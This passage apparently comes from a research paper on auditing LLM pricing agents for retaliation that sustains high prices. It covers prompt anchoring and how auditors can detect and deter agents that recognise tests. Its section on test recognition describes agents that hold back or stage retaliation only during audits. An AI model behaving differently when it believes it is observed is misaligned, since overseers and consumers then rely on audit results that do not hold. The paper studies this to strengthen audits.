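Numbers in a prompt can also affect the agent's actions for reasons unrelated to incentives. Tran and Yu added a line to the prompt that gave 1.34 as a "reference price", without saying what it was for. Twelve of the nineteen trained Qwen3-0.6B agents they tested then charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90 percent of rounds, although none opened at that price without the line. A record also contains many numbers, so an agent may match a price cut only because it copies the latest price it sees. The cut is equally unprofitable for the rival whatever the agent's reason for matching it, but an agent that is only copying may stop matching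 cuts if the record is presented differently. Ye and colleagues have shown that format alone can change a model's play.

The auditor can check typed-in histories by recreating some of them through actual play and comparing the agent's responses. If the responses differ, only those from actual play should count.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also act differently because it notices that it is being tested. An agent that holds back its retaliation during an audit would look harmless, while one that retaliates only during audits would make high prices look better protected than they are.

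A frozen agent responds only to its input, so it must respond with the same probabilities if a test gives it exactly the same input as a real market would, including any notes and tool results. An agent is therefore less likely to recognize a test run in a copy of a running market than one run in an artificial market, because the copy's input is identical to the original's until the forced deviation. After that, the agent could recognize the test from the deviation itself if real partners never do anything similar.

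Auditors can look for clues that reveal a test by mixing test records with records of real deviations and asking a second copy of the model to tell them apart. If the copy does better than chance, the test contains a clue that the agent could use. If it doesn't, the agent might still respond to a clue that the copy did not report. When the logs contain real deviations by the agent's counterparts, auditors can check more directly by comparing the agent's responses to those with its responses to forced ones.

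Random audits take a different approach and make it risky for an agent to treat any deviation as real. Suppose retaliating secretly in a real market is worth 1 to an agent, while retaliating in an audit costs it 9. If a fraction q of the deviations it sees are tests and it can't tell which, retaliation is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 9,

or q < 0.1. An agent that weighs these payoffs will stop retaliating once more than one deviation in ten is a test. Its restraint then depends on the audits, so a finding that it does not retaliate holds only as long as they continue.
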